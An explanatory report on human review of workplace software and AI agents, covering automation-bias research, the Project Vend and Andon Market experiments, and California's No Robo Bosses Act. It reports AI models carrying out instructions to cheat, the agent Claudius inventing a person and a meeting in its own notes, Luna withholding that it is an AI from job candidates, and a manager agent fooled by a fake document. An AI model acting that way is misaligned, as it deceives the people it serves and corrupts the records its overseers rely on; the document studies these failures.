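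A doctor who reads the same case description as a language model may have little to add to a good answer from the model. The hotline staff had something to add because they had heard the caller. Someone who reviews a dismissal can be in the hotline staff's position if she calls the worker, but not if she only reads the data the software has already used.

### Dishonesty and vague instructions

All these studies concern someone who receives a system's advice. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), participants instead gave a machine its instructions, like a manager who sets up a system rather than an employee who reviews its output.

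Participants rolled a die ten times in private and received one US cent for each point they reported. Someone who reported honestly could expect about 35 cents, while someone who always reported a six would receive 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine to report for them in one of three ways. Some specified what the machine should report for each possible roll. Some chose one of three sets of examples to train it on, two of which contained false reports. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did in each group.

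| How the rolls were reported | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---:|
| By the participant | about 95% |
| By a machine with a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| By a machine trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| By a machine with a goal set on a dial | about 15% |

The figures were similar in both studies. Köbis and colleagues explain them by how morally uncomfortable it is to cheat. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same result without saying, or perhaps thinking about, how the machine will produce it. But the dial also named profit as one of the two aims, which may have tempted participants as well as given them an excuse.

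The experiment is relevant to managers because they often set goals rather than rules. Suppose a manager tells a scheduling program to reduce labour costs by 8 per cent, and it does so by leaving the last ten minutes of each shift off the record. If she had written that rule herself, an investigator could find it and ask her about it. Instead, the investigator finds only a reasonable budget target. She still chose the goal and could have asked how the program had met it. But the stakes in the experiment were a few cents and nobody lost a job, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many managers would cheat.

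People who wrote instructions in ordinary language cheated less than those who used the dial. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both human and machine agents, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people, but the machines complied more often. In this dice study and another in which participants could evade a tax, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out roughly 60 per cent of them in the tax study and 95 per cent in the dice study.

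The models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instruction worked better than adding a general reminder about honesty. Even so, the human agents' refusals show something a firm can lose when it automates a task. If a manager asks a clerk to falsify timesheets, the clerk may refuse and can later testify that he received the order.

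### Does human review legitimise bad software?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that laws requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 documents, including 23 enacted or proposed laws, and found that they assumed people could supervise algorithms, although most of the research suggested otherwise.

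His evidence includes reviewers who trusted a system too much and others who overrode it unhelpfully. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the software had recommended releasing. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. How often reviewers disagree with a system is therefore a poor measure of whether they improve its decisions.

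Green thinks ineffective review also protects the software from criticism. An agency that wants to buy an unreliable system can reassure the public that a human will make the final decision. His example is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and received written warnings about its limits. The court upheld the defendant Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if judges may use it only for sentences they would have imposed anyway. To improve sentencing, it has to influence some sentences, and the court then needs a better safeguard than the judge's ability to ignore it.

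He would move the main safeguard from the reviewer to the decision to adopt the system. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of review works, and obtain public approval before using it. If staff have to overrule a system constantly, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

This would at least make clear who chose the system. But approval in advance can also fail. An Australian Cabinet committee approved Robodebt from a document that left out the legal objection, and no one reading a proposal for the Allegheny program could have foreseen that a later fault would give it the wrong data. Green himself cites the hotline study, in which staff caught many errors. His evidence is enough to reject the assumption that human review generally works, but not to conclude that it cannot work.

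### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who fails to prevent an error may still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

Elish developed the idea from accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators failed to realise that a valve was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on them. An indicator light had misled them, because it showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched itself off after the speed sensors iced over. The pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely been able to practise because of automation. They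 made serious mistakes, but in conditions that other people had designed.

Office workers can be in a similar position. Adensamer and colleagues point out that staff usually remain responsible for decisions they make with software, although they had no say in introducing it and may only partly understand it. Their managers also expect them to decide faster than before. In Ines's case, the cleaning company could discipline the area manager for ignoring the alert, but this would not affect the operations director who had kept the threshold, and the next manager would receive just as many alerts.

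None of the scandals and company cases described so far clearly ended with an ordinary reviewer taking the public blame, though employers may have disciplined some privately. Staff with targets like those STAT reported at naviHealth risk punishment for overruling the system as well as blame for following it.

### What helps reviewers

Defenders of human review can reply that many of its failures come from poor working conditions. A firm could train its reviewers, give them more time, show them the reasons for each decision, and let them overrule the system without penalty. The evidence supports some of these measures better than others.

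Training does not reliably remove automation bias, which has persisted in studies even after people were explicitly told to verify a system's output. Practice at making the decision without software may help more, as it seems to have done at the hotline. A firm could preserve this skill by having reviewers decide some cases before they see the score.

Giving reviewers more time probably helps, since research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite links time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on automated advice. But reviewers without independent information can only spend the extra time on the same file.

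Explanations do not always help reviewers. In studies that Green reviews, explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and transparency about a model made it harder for them to spot its errors. An explanation tends to direct attention to the factors the software used, but the mistake may lie in something it left out. The hotline staff received no explanation of the score, but they could check the original records. For a reviewer, "reliability score fell because of missed check-ins" is less useful than the times and places of the check-ins, which she can compare with the cleaner's account.

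Reviewers need authority, though they can use it badly, as the American judges show. Authority works better when reviewers are also accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and earlier research found that people who expect to justify their decisions to others rely on software less uncritically. A reviewer who has to record what she checked, and may have to defend it to the worker's representative, has a reason to examine the decision. Her employer also has to give her enough time to do so, or these requirements only make her easier to blame for the software's mistakes.

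Adensamer and colleagues worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour on guidelines and a digital tool, Vera, that help an organisation assign responsibility when it introduces such software. The tool is meant to reveal what they call a responsibility vacuum, a task for which nobody is responsible. It could have shown the cleaning company that it had not assigned anyone to read the check-in log, but not whether the person it then appointed would do the job well.

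### Formal and real authority

An economic theory from 1997 helps explain why a reviewer can have the final say and still not make the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information.

In their model, a supervisor has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate can recommend one. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither of them wants to pick one at random. Each can try to learn more about the projects. If the supervisor succeeds, she chooses the project she prefers. If she does not, she accepts the subordinate's recommendation as long as it is more likely to help than to harm her. The subordinate then makes the decision in practice, although the supervisor still has formal authority.

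The supervisor also has less reason to investigate if she can rely on her subordinate. Let *B* be her gain from the best project, *e* the probability that he is informed, and *a* the probability that his preferred project is also best for her. If she remains uninformed, her expected gain is *aeB*, so learning the facts herself is worth an extra *B*(1 − *ae*). If *B* is £1,000 and both probabilities are 0.9, his advice is worth £810 and investigating adds at most £190. If both probabilities are 0.5, his advice is worth £250 and investigating can add up to £750. Aghion and Tirole also show that the subordinate has more real authority when the supervisor is overloaded or the decision is urgent.

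They were writing about people, whereas software has no preferred project of its own. Its output reflects the goals, data and thresholds that somebody chose. So when an uninformed reviewer approves that output, real authority lies with whoever configured the system, even if that person never sees the case. The hotline staff kept some real authority because they had information the program lacked. Cigna's doctors could have had hardly any, because they spent only about a second on each claim.

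### When is a check worth the money?

Even when a reviewer can get the information she needs, someone has to pay for her time. The safety report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. Firms face a similar choice on a larger scale when they decide how much reviewing time to pay for.

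Suppose a firm's software flags workers for dismissal. Checking a flag costs £10, 5 per cent of flags are wrong, and a check catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. If the firm checks 1,000 flags, it spends £10,000. Fifty flags are wrong and the reviewers catch 40 of them, so each wrongful dismissal they prevent costs £250. Checking therefore pays only if a wrongful dismissal costs the firm more than

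£10 / (0.05 × 0.8) = £250.

Now suppose a wrongly dismissed worker loses £4,000 in wages. Few workers sue, so each mistake costs the firm only £100 on average. Checking all 1,000 flags would save the workers £160,000 but the firm only £4,000, less than half of what the checks cost. A firm that cared only about money would not check, even though its workers would gain 16 times the cost. If workers bear the entire loss, the firm has no financial reason to check at any price.

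By the same calculation, better software may weaken the case for review. If only 1 per cent of flags are wrong, checking pays only when a mistake costs the firm more than £1,250. Fewer people are wrongly dismissed, but each of them is less likely to have had anyone look at her case. Cheaper checks strengthen the case for review. If the alert about Ines had shown the two buildings where her check-ins were missing, a manager might have needed only £2 worth of time to see the problem. At the original error rate, checking would then pay whenever a mistake cost the firm more than £50. A law that makes firms compensate wrongly dismissed workers can also make checking worthwhile.

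The model leaves out the mistakes that reviewers introduce. If they also wrongly clear 2 per cent of the workers whom the software flagged correctly, and each of these mistakes costs the firm £200, the average cost of a check rises by £3.80 and the threshold rises from £250 to £345. If reviewers make many such mistakes, as Green's evidence about judges suggests they might, review could do more harm than good.

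In practice, the 80 per cent catch rate will fall if reviewers are tired, lack independent information or have to meet a target for agreeing with the software. The model also omits the cost of replacing good workers, damage to the firm's reputation, and the value to an accused person of having somebody listen to her, even if the decision stands.

Finally, the model treats each error as separate, but many errors have a common cause. A reviewer who discovers that one basement has no phone signal can prevent every future dismissal it would have caused, so her check may be worth far more than the one job it saves. A firm that never checks its flags will not find the basement, and it needs to investigate at least a random sample to learn that 5 per cent of them are wrong.

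## AI agents that manage work

A language-model agent can take over more of a manager's job than a score or a fixed rule can. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers make it an agent by giving it a goal and connecting it to tools such as email, a web browser and a payment card. The model writes a step, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. This lets the agent plan a week's work, hand tasks to people or other agents, and explain its decisions in writing.

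The program that dismissed Ines had a threshold of 70, which an investigator could trace to the supplier and the operations director. Suppose the cleaning company had instead told an agent to keep clients happy and costs down. The agent might have treated missed check-ins as a sign of unreliability and dismissed Ines by email, though no one at either company had written a rule about check-ins. The people who chose the goal and gave the agent the power to dismiss staff would be responsible for those choices, but they could hardly have predicted this result. This case is therefore closer to Matthias's responsibility gap than any of Amazon's fixed thresholds are.

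An AI agent would at least have given Ines reasons. But a language model can write plausible reasons for almost any decision, even if they had nothing to do with it. If an investigator later asks the agent why it dismissed her, the model generates a new explanation, not a record of how it made the decision.

### Anthropic's office shop

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude language models run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was nicknamed Claudius. According to its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it was to "generate profits" from the shop "by stocking it with popular products" and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

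Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, over Slack. It could search the web, keep notes, and use email to contact wholesalers and ask for physical help. The emails all went to Andon Labs, which restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

The shop lost money. A customer offered US$100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost US$15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told people to pay into an account it had invented. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25 per cent discount when they were 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

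On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which the security team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation and resumed selling snacks.

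Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. The agent's notes gave a specific and fairly plausible explanation, so an auditor who had only the notes might have accepted it. Weber valued written files because they show what an official knew, but this file described an event that had not happened, and only the security team could have shown that it was false. One episode with an old model doesn't establish how often agents invent explanations, but it does show that a log in the agent's own words needs to be checked against another source.

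Anthropic blamed many of the errors on poor tools and instructions, and concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". The company sells the models such managers would run on, though it also published their failures in detail. It argued that an agent would not have to be perfect for firms to adopt it, only competitive with people at a lower cost.

### A chief executive with the same blind spots

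Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database and could always see what it had paid for its stock. It ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. It still could not pay suppliers, so it had to ask a human before every purchase.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash refused a hundred or more requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic thought the business might have started to make money despite Seymour Cash's management.

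The company attributed this to the two agents running on the same model and so having many of the same weaknesses. Shared weaknesses make one agent less effective at supervising another. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 mistakes and a second agent catches 70 per cent of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 30 remain. If 60 of them come from a blind spot that both agents share, the second agent catches only 28 of the other 40, and 72 remain.

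Anthropic got better results from a simpler change, which was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. The company concluded that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, since procedures and checklists help an organisation remember its earlier mistakes.

People still had to step in. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at US$10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Told by a colleague that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that the chief executive would have to approve the job anyway, much as the personnel office had referred Ines to her area manager.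 In a later test by reporters from The Wall Street Journal, quoted on the forum Hacker News, the chief executive agent accepted, on the basis of a fake board document, that everything in the shop was free.

The bankruptcy mentioned in Claudius's instructions threatened no one, because an agent has no money of its own to lose. Anthropic does not say in either report which company covered the losses. But employees of the two companies were clearly in charge. They had set the goal, could read the messages, and took back control when Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive. They were also testing the agent on themselves, with little at stake beyond the price of some snacks and metal cubes.

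### A shop with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop where an AI agent called Luna manages people. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at US$7,500 a month and gave Luna US$100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff.

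The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans* reports that Luna had job advertisements online soon after Andon Labs started it, and later offered jobs to about half of the people it interviewed. Some of them did not realise they were talking to an AI. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) quotes Luna as saying that it left this fact out of the advertisement because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. Although that is a clear business reason, candidates would want to know a fact that might make them turn down a job, which is also a reason to tell them.

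An archived copy of Andon Market's home page calls Luna the shop's owner and the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique". But Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, signed the lease and helped with permits, and told Business Insider that it formally employs everyone there, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company said. A blog post in the agent's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck, though the Sarah episode is a reason for some caution about an agent's description of its own independence.

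Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the AI-managed shop has no clear purpose except to advertise Andon Labs, the startup behind it. Andon Labs says it wants to find out how such agents fail before other firms rely on them. The shop can serve both purposes, and the failures it has made public are more informative than its slogans.

The AI agent Luna was a lenient manager, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a report in The New York Times. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. It posted one employee's salary in a public Slack channel and often messaged people late at night and at weekends. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," said Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning.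 Luna had lost US$62,000 by then.

Two people from the digital psychiatry division of a Boston hospital tried to buy two mugs there in June. Customers pay by speaking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline. No one had authorised the employee in the shop to take cash, a card or an online payment. The visitors exchanged emails with the agent for about two weeks before the mugs arrived, broken. In the shop, they could not reach the system that had the power to sell to them, only an employee who did not. Arendt's complainant has the same problem with offices, with more at stake.

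Andon Labs runs a similar experiment at a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent there advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of how the agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Andon Labs operates both the café and the shop and chooses what to publish about them, so the café experiment does little to confirm the findings from the shop.

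### Who dismissed the late worker?

According to headlines in August 2026, an AI had fired a human for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI agent, had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Agents like Luna are prone to this because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once and depends on notes for the rest.

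According to The Next Web, Andon Labs intervened and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* adds that the agent first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. If this is right, the company rejected the warning. The outlet is minor and does not say what the guidance was.

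In either version, Andon Labs picked the case, asked the question, had the attendance records and made the final decision. Its staff were the decision owners because they had the authority, the information and presumably the time to decide otherwise. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an automatically written entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, nevertheless states that the AI fired the employee. The database has a disclaimer that its entries do not represent official views, but anyone who relied on this one would blame the agent for a decision that people had reviewed and carried out.

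The worker's side of the story depends on messages that only the company can produce. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued increasingly serious warnings and arranged extra training for months. Entrepreneur reports that employees were late 27 times and that Luna's only response was some version of "no worries". The two accounts are unlikely to both be right about the same worker and period. If Entrepreneur's account is right, Luna repeatedly told the worker that lateness did not matter, and the worker then lost the job under a policy that Luna had forgotten.

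Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner, and that the case did not show AI to be more ruthless. That seems fair, but Luna's leniency may come from Anthropic training the model to be helpful, which is Anthropic's own explanation for Claudius's discounts. A firm could instruct an agent to be strict, and the staff would then depend on how well it followed the instruction and remembered the exceptions.

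### How many decisions can a person check?

Andon Labs could examine this dismissal closely because it had only one shop and three employees, and the purpose of the experiment was to observe them. An ordinary firm would use agents to save its managers' time, so it would be less likely to look into a dismissal this carefully.

Suppose an agent makes 60 decisions a day and a supervisor needs five minutes to reconstruct each one. Checking them all would take five hours a day for one agent and 50 hours for ten, so a supervisor of ten agents might check a random tenth of their 600 decisions instead. If one decision in 100 is wrong, the agents make six mistakes a day, and the sample contains fewer than one of them on average. Over several weeks she would learn what kinds of mistake the agents make, but sampling would not protect the person affected by a mistake made today. To protect that person,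 she would have to review every decision of certain kinds, such as dismissals and changes to pay, and sample the rest.

Firms may prefer to let the agent ask for help when it needs it, as Luna does with "the Board". This is cheap, but it works only if the agent recognises that it has a problem. Claudius did not identify a problem with the onion contract, and Luna had forgotten the policy it was failing to enforce. In both cases someone intervened without being asked. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves", and none had made a meaningful profit even though the company's staff regularly intervened. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, so supervisors have less reason to keep looking for them.

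### The emperor's draft reply

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that a ruler can keep every formal power and still lose control to those who prepare the decisions. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, but Niu draws on the history of imperial China and describes three ways in which rulers there lost control.

Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer at court and called it a horse. He later had the officials who said it was a deer prosecuted, and after that nobody dared to correct him. Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried military messages came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a campaign, it could not affect his decision. The first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 in order to rule alone, and then could not cope with the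 paperwork. His successors' secretaries attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own reply, and he usually approved the draft because it was much less work.

Niu finds a modern counterpart to each. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to agree with its user. Search software selects which documents reach the model. A fluent draft is also much easier to approve than to check. In 2023, a New York lawyer submitted a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer took the blame, but Niu attributes the failure to the arrangement as well as to him.

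The paper also includes a small statistical test covering ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu compared each country with itself over time and found that it was less likely to have any entry in a public database of AI incidents after its government had moved more services online. A rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of online services went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in that probability. Niu suggests that digital administrations may absorb their failures before the public notices them.

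The test only weakly supports this. The standard error is half the size of the estimate, and a second version gave a clearer result but used only six countries. Niu concedes that few recorded failures might mean a safer government. The database also includes failures by private companies, which have little to do with how many public services are online.

Robodebt, one of Niu's examples, only partly fits the theory. Niu writes that the automated system shielded the Cabinet from the effects of its policy. But officials, not software, removed the legal objection from the document that went to Cabinet, and newspapers were reporting wrong debts within months of the scheme's expansion. The case supports the claim that whoever writes the draft has power over the decision, and suggests that people can use this power without AI. An agent would make drafts easier to produce and more numerous, and it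 might leave out a warning without anyone having decided to.

One of Niu's remedies is to have the software list, for each important decision, the documents it found but did not use, with a reason for each. An agent recommending a dismissal would then have to list the messages in which it had told the worker not to worry. Niu would also require a written case against each proposal and a pause during which the approver must ask for evidence or give reasons. These measures would deliberately slow approval, and they would also give an overloaded supervisor more to read. Niu doubts that competing firms would adopt them unless governments required it.

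### Can an agent answer for anything?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that an AI agent cannot itself be accountable. Organisations hold people responsible partly by rewarding and punishing them, which works because people care throughout their lives about their freedom, income and reputation. Switching a program off protects others from it but does not punish anyone. Developers can make a program respond to penalties, but its operator can just as easily remove that response or delete the program's memory of the penalties.

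If people treat the agent as responsible anyway, the result is what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink: the blame goes to something that cannot bear it, and nobody looks for the person who should. Putting an agent on the organisation chart gives people a name to blame. A Boston Consulting Group study reported by Fortune (2026) offers some evidence that people do shift blame to AI. Nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union described AI as a teammate or employee, and human staff were more likely to blame these AI "employees" for mistakes.

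Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from how people design an organisation and its software, and are not an inevitable effect of AI. Their framework for public agencies has three rules. A human must be accountable for every decision that involves AI, and must have real discretion and something to lose. People must be able to verify that the system works correctly. An agency should not introduce AI where it would weaken the faithful application of the law or the long-term stability of the civil service. The last rule reflects a worry that copies of one model would not resist a bad instruction in the ways that many officials with different consciences can.

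The second rule is the most open to dispute. In their view, people can always verify an AI system in a bureaucracy, because they can read its inputs and outputs even if they cannot follow how the model works. For instance, if a system marks where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right. Niu would answer that this official has now done the work the system was supposed to save. A check can be possible but take too much work to do routinely.

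Some management decisions are harder to verify than a comparison of documents. Luna turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. A supervisor can confirm that they had none, but not whether they would have been good shop assistants, because the shop never employed them. Firms can't verify this kind of decision by human recruiters either, yet they still use them. A strict version of the rule would bar agents from decisions that people have always made on equally limited evidence. A milder version would require the firm to compare samples of the agent's choices with those of experienced managers, and to name the person who must act if the agent's choices are worse.

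### When organisations no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) examines societies rather than single decisions. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote, buy things and make rules, but also because these institutions need human work to function. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI systems did most of the work, that reason would weaken, even if no system ever disobeyed. Competition would push each firm and state to replace people, and as people lost economic power, they would have less political influence to oppose the change.

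Workers could lose the influence they have over employers who need their labor. Amazon's warehouse in Staten Island is a small-scale example of this influence. Its workers could form a union to make the company negotiate because it needed them to pack parcels. Similarly, a clerk who refuses to falsify timesheets has influence because the work stops until the manager finds somebody else.

The argument is a forecast, and nobody can yet test its main step. People without economic importance do not always lose political influence. Pensioners, for example, no longer work, but they vote in large numbers and many governments take great care not to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among working relatives and voters who expect to grow old themselves, and that a whole population without work would have no such allies. Legislators could also decide that people must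 hold certain positions even if this costs more, although competition with countries that had no such rule would make it harder to keep.

The shop in San Francisco is far from losing its accountable decision-makers. Luna, the AI agent that manages it, cannot stack shelves and gets some help from the staff with the rota. The staff can also tell Andon Labs when Luna gets something wrong, and so far the company has had good reason to listen.

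## Laws that require a human to decide

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, a few weeks after newspapers reported that an AI had dismissed a shop worker in San Francisco. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not dismiss or discipline an employee based solely on the output of an automated decision system. The European Union has stricter rules to protect people who work through apps. It has also adopted rules for AI systems that monitor or evaluate other staff, but has postponed them until December 2027. The United Kingdom passed a law in 2025 that relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions.

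All these laws rely on human reviewers, although the experiments suggest that reviewers often fail. The laws differ in what the reviewer must do and in what a worker can demand if the review was careless.

### What California's law requires

The act, SB 947, applies to private and public employers. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The process must produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. An agent like Luna, which recommended a dismissal, would meet this definition. The program that dismissed Ines is a harder case because it counted missed check-ins and compared the result with 70. That might be data analytics, but the act excludes calculators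 and databases, and her employer could argue that the program was little more than a calculator or database.

An employer may never rely solely on the system. If it relies on the system "primarily", it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the system's output or other information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the personnel file, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to dismiss or discipline anyone. An employer that relies on the system less heavily has none of these duties.

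The act also forbids employers from using such systems to infer an employee's race, religion or other protected status, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it.

Gig workers generally get no protection because the act covers only employees, and a 2020 California ballot measure generally treats app-based drivers as independent contractors. No clause in the act mentions gig workers by name, although National Law Review (2026) describes a specific exclusion for them. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier drafts referred to "workers" and covered deactivation, the closing of a worker's account. Legislators removed both terms late in the process but missed one "deactivation" in the clause on the burden of proof. Someone whom a company has wrongly classified as a contractor could still get protection, but she would first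 have to win a claim that she is an employee.

### A warehouse dismissal under the act

Teresa, a hypothetical worker, collects orders in a warehouse in Fresno. Software uses her scans to give her a weekly score from 0 to 100 and recommends dismissal if the score stays below 40 for three weeks. In September 2027 the company moves her to an upper floor, where the goods lift keeps breaking down. The software records her waiting time as idle time, and her score falls to 36. After three weeks below 40, the software recommends dismissing her.

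The company may not simply let the software send a termination letter. If it wants to base the dismissal primarily on the software's recommendation, it has to ask a person to corroborate that recommendation. A careful manager might compare Teresa's scans with those of others on the same floor, or ask her why she had been so slow. Once he learned about the lift, he would probably conclude that the score was misleading, and the company could no longer use it. The company could still dismiss her for another reason, or without giving one, because employment in California is generally at will.

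If the manager corroborates the recommendation, the company must give Teresa a separate written notice when it tells her of the dismissal. The notice must be in plain language, and in the language the company normally uses with its staff. It must state that the company relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that the company may not retaliate against her for using her rights. It must also tell her how to reach a human who can give her more information.

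She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used. If she received a list of her idle periods by date and time, she could compare it with the lift's repair log. But the company might reply only that her idle time had been high in September, and the act does not make clear whether that is enough. The act does not expressly entitle her to the threshold of 40 or the weight of each factor. The company also does not have to reconsider the dismissal, and the person named in the notice need not have the power to reverse it.

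Suppose the manager opens a dashboard, sees the score of 36 and the total idle time, and clicks "confirm" after 20 seconds. The company could argue that this complies, since the act lets him use the same data as the software. It could also point out that the legislature removed a requirement for the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. That requirement was in a version of the bill described in a June 2026 analysis for the California Legislature.

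Teresa's lawyer could answer that the act requires a human to corroborate the decision, and that the idle-time figure can't corroborate a decision based on it. Checking the figure again shows that the software added up her idle time correctly, but not that she deserved to lose her job. The wording supports both sides, because elsewhere the act refers to corroborating the system's output rather than the decision. A California court might ask what the manager had contributed, as the Amsterdam appeal judges did with Uber's reviewers, but the act doesn't clearly require it to. The ban on using misleading outputs is little help here, because the manager never looked closely enough to conclude that the score was misleading.

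### When does an employer "primarily" rely on software?

The act does not define "primarily." Suppose Teresa's employer has 600 pickers and its software flags 30 of them. Managers spend an hour on each flagged worker's personnel file and dismiss 12. The company could say it relied primarily on the files, because reviewing them took up nearly all the managers' time. But the managers opened only the 30 files the software flagged, so without the software the 12 would still have their jobs. Some of the other 570 workers may have had records that were just as bad.

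If the company's reading is right, it does not have to give the 12 a notice or a description of their data. It therefore has a reason to understate the software's role, as Uber did in Amsterdam.

The legislature partly anticipated this problem. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because the employer has the records. But an employer that believes it relied on the system only a little won't send a notice, so the worker may never learn that the system was used.

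Other California rules may fill some of this gap. SB 947 leaves in place the state's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which require companies to notify people in advance, but only if the technology fully or largely replaces human judgment. It also preserves a separate law on warehouse quotas.

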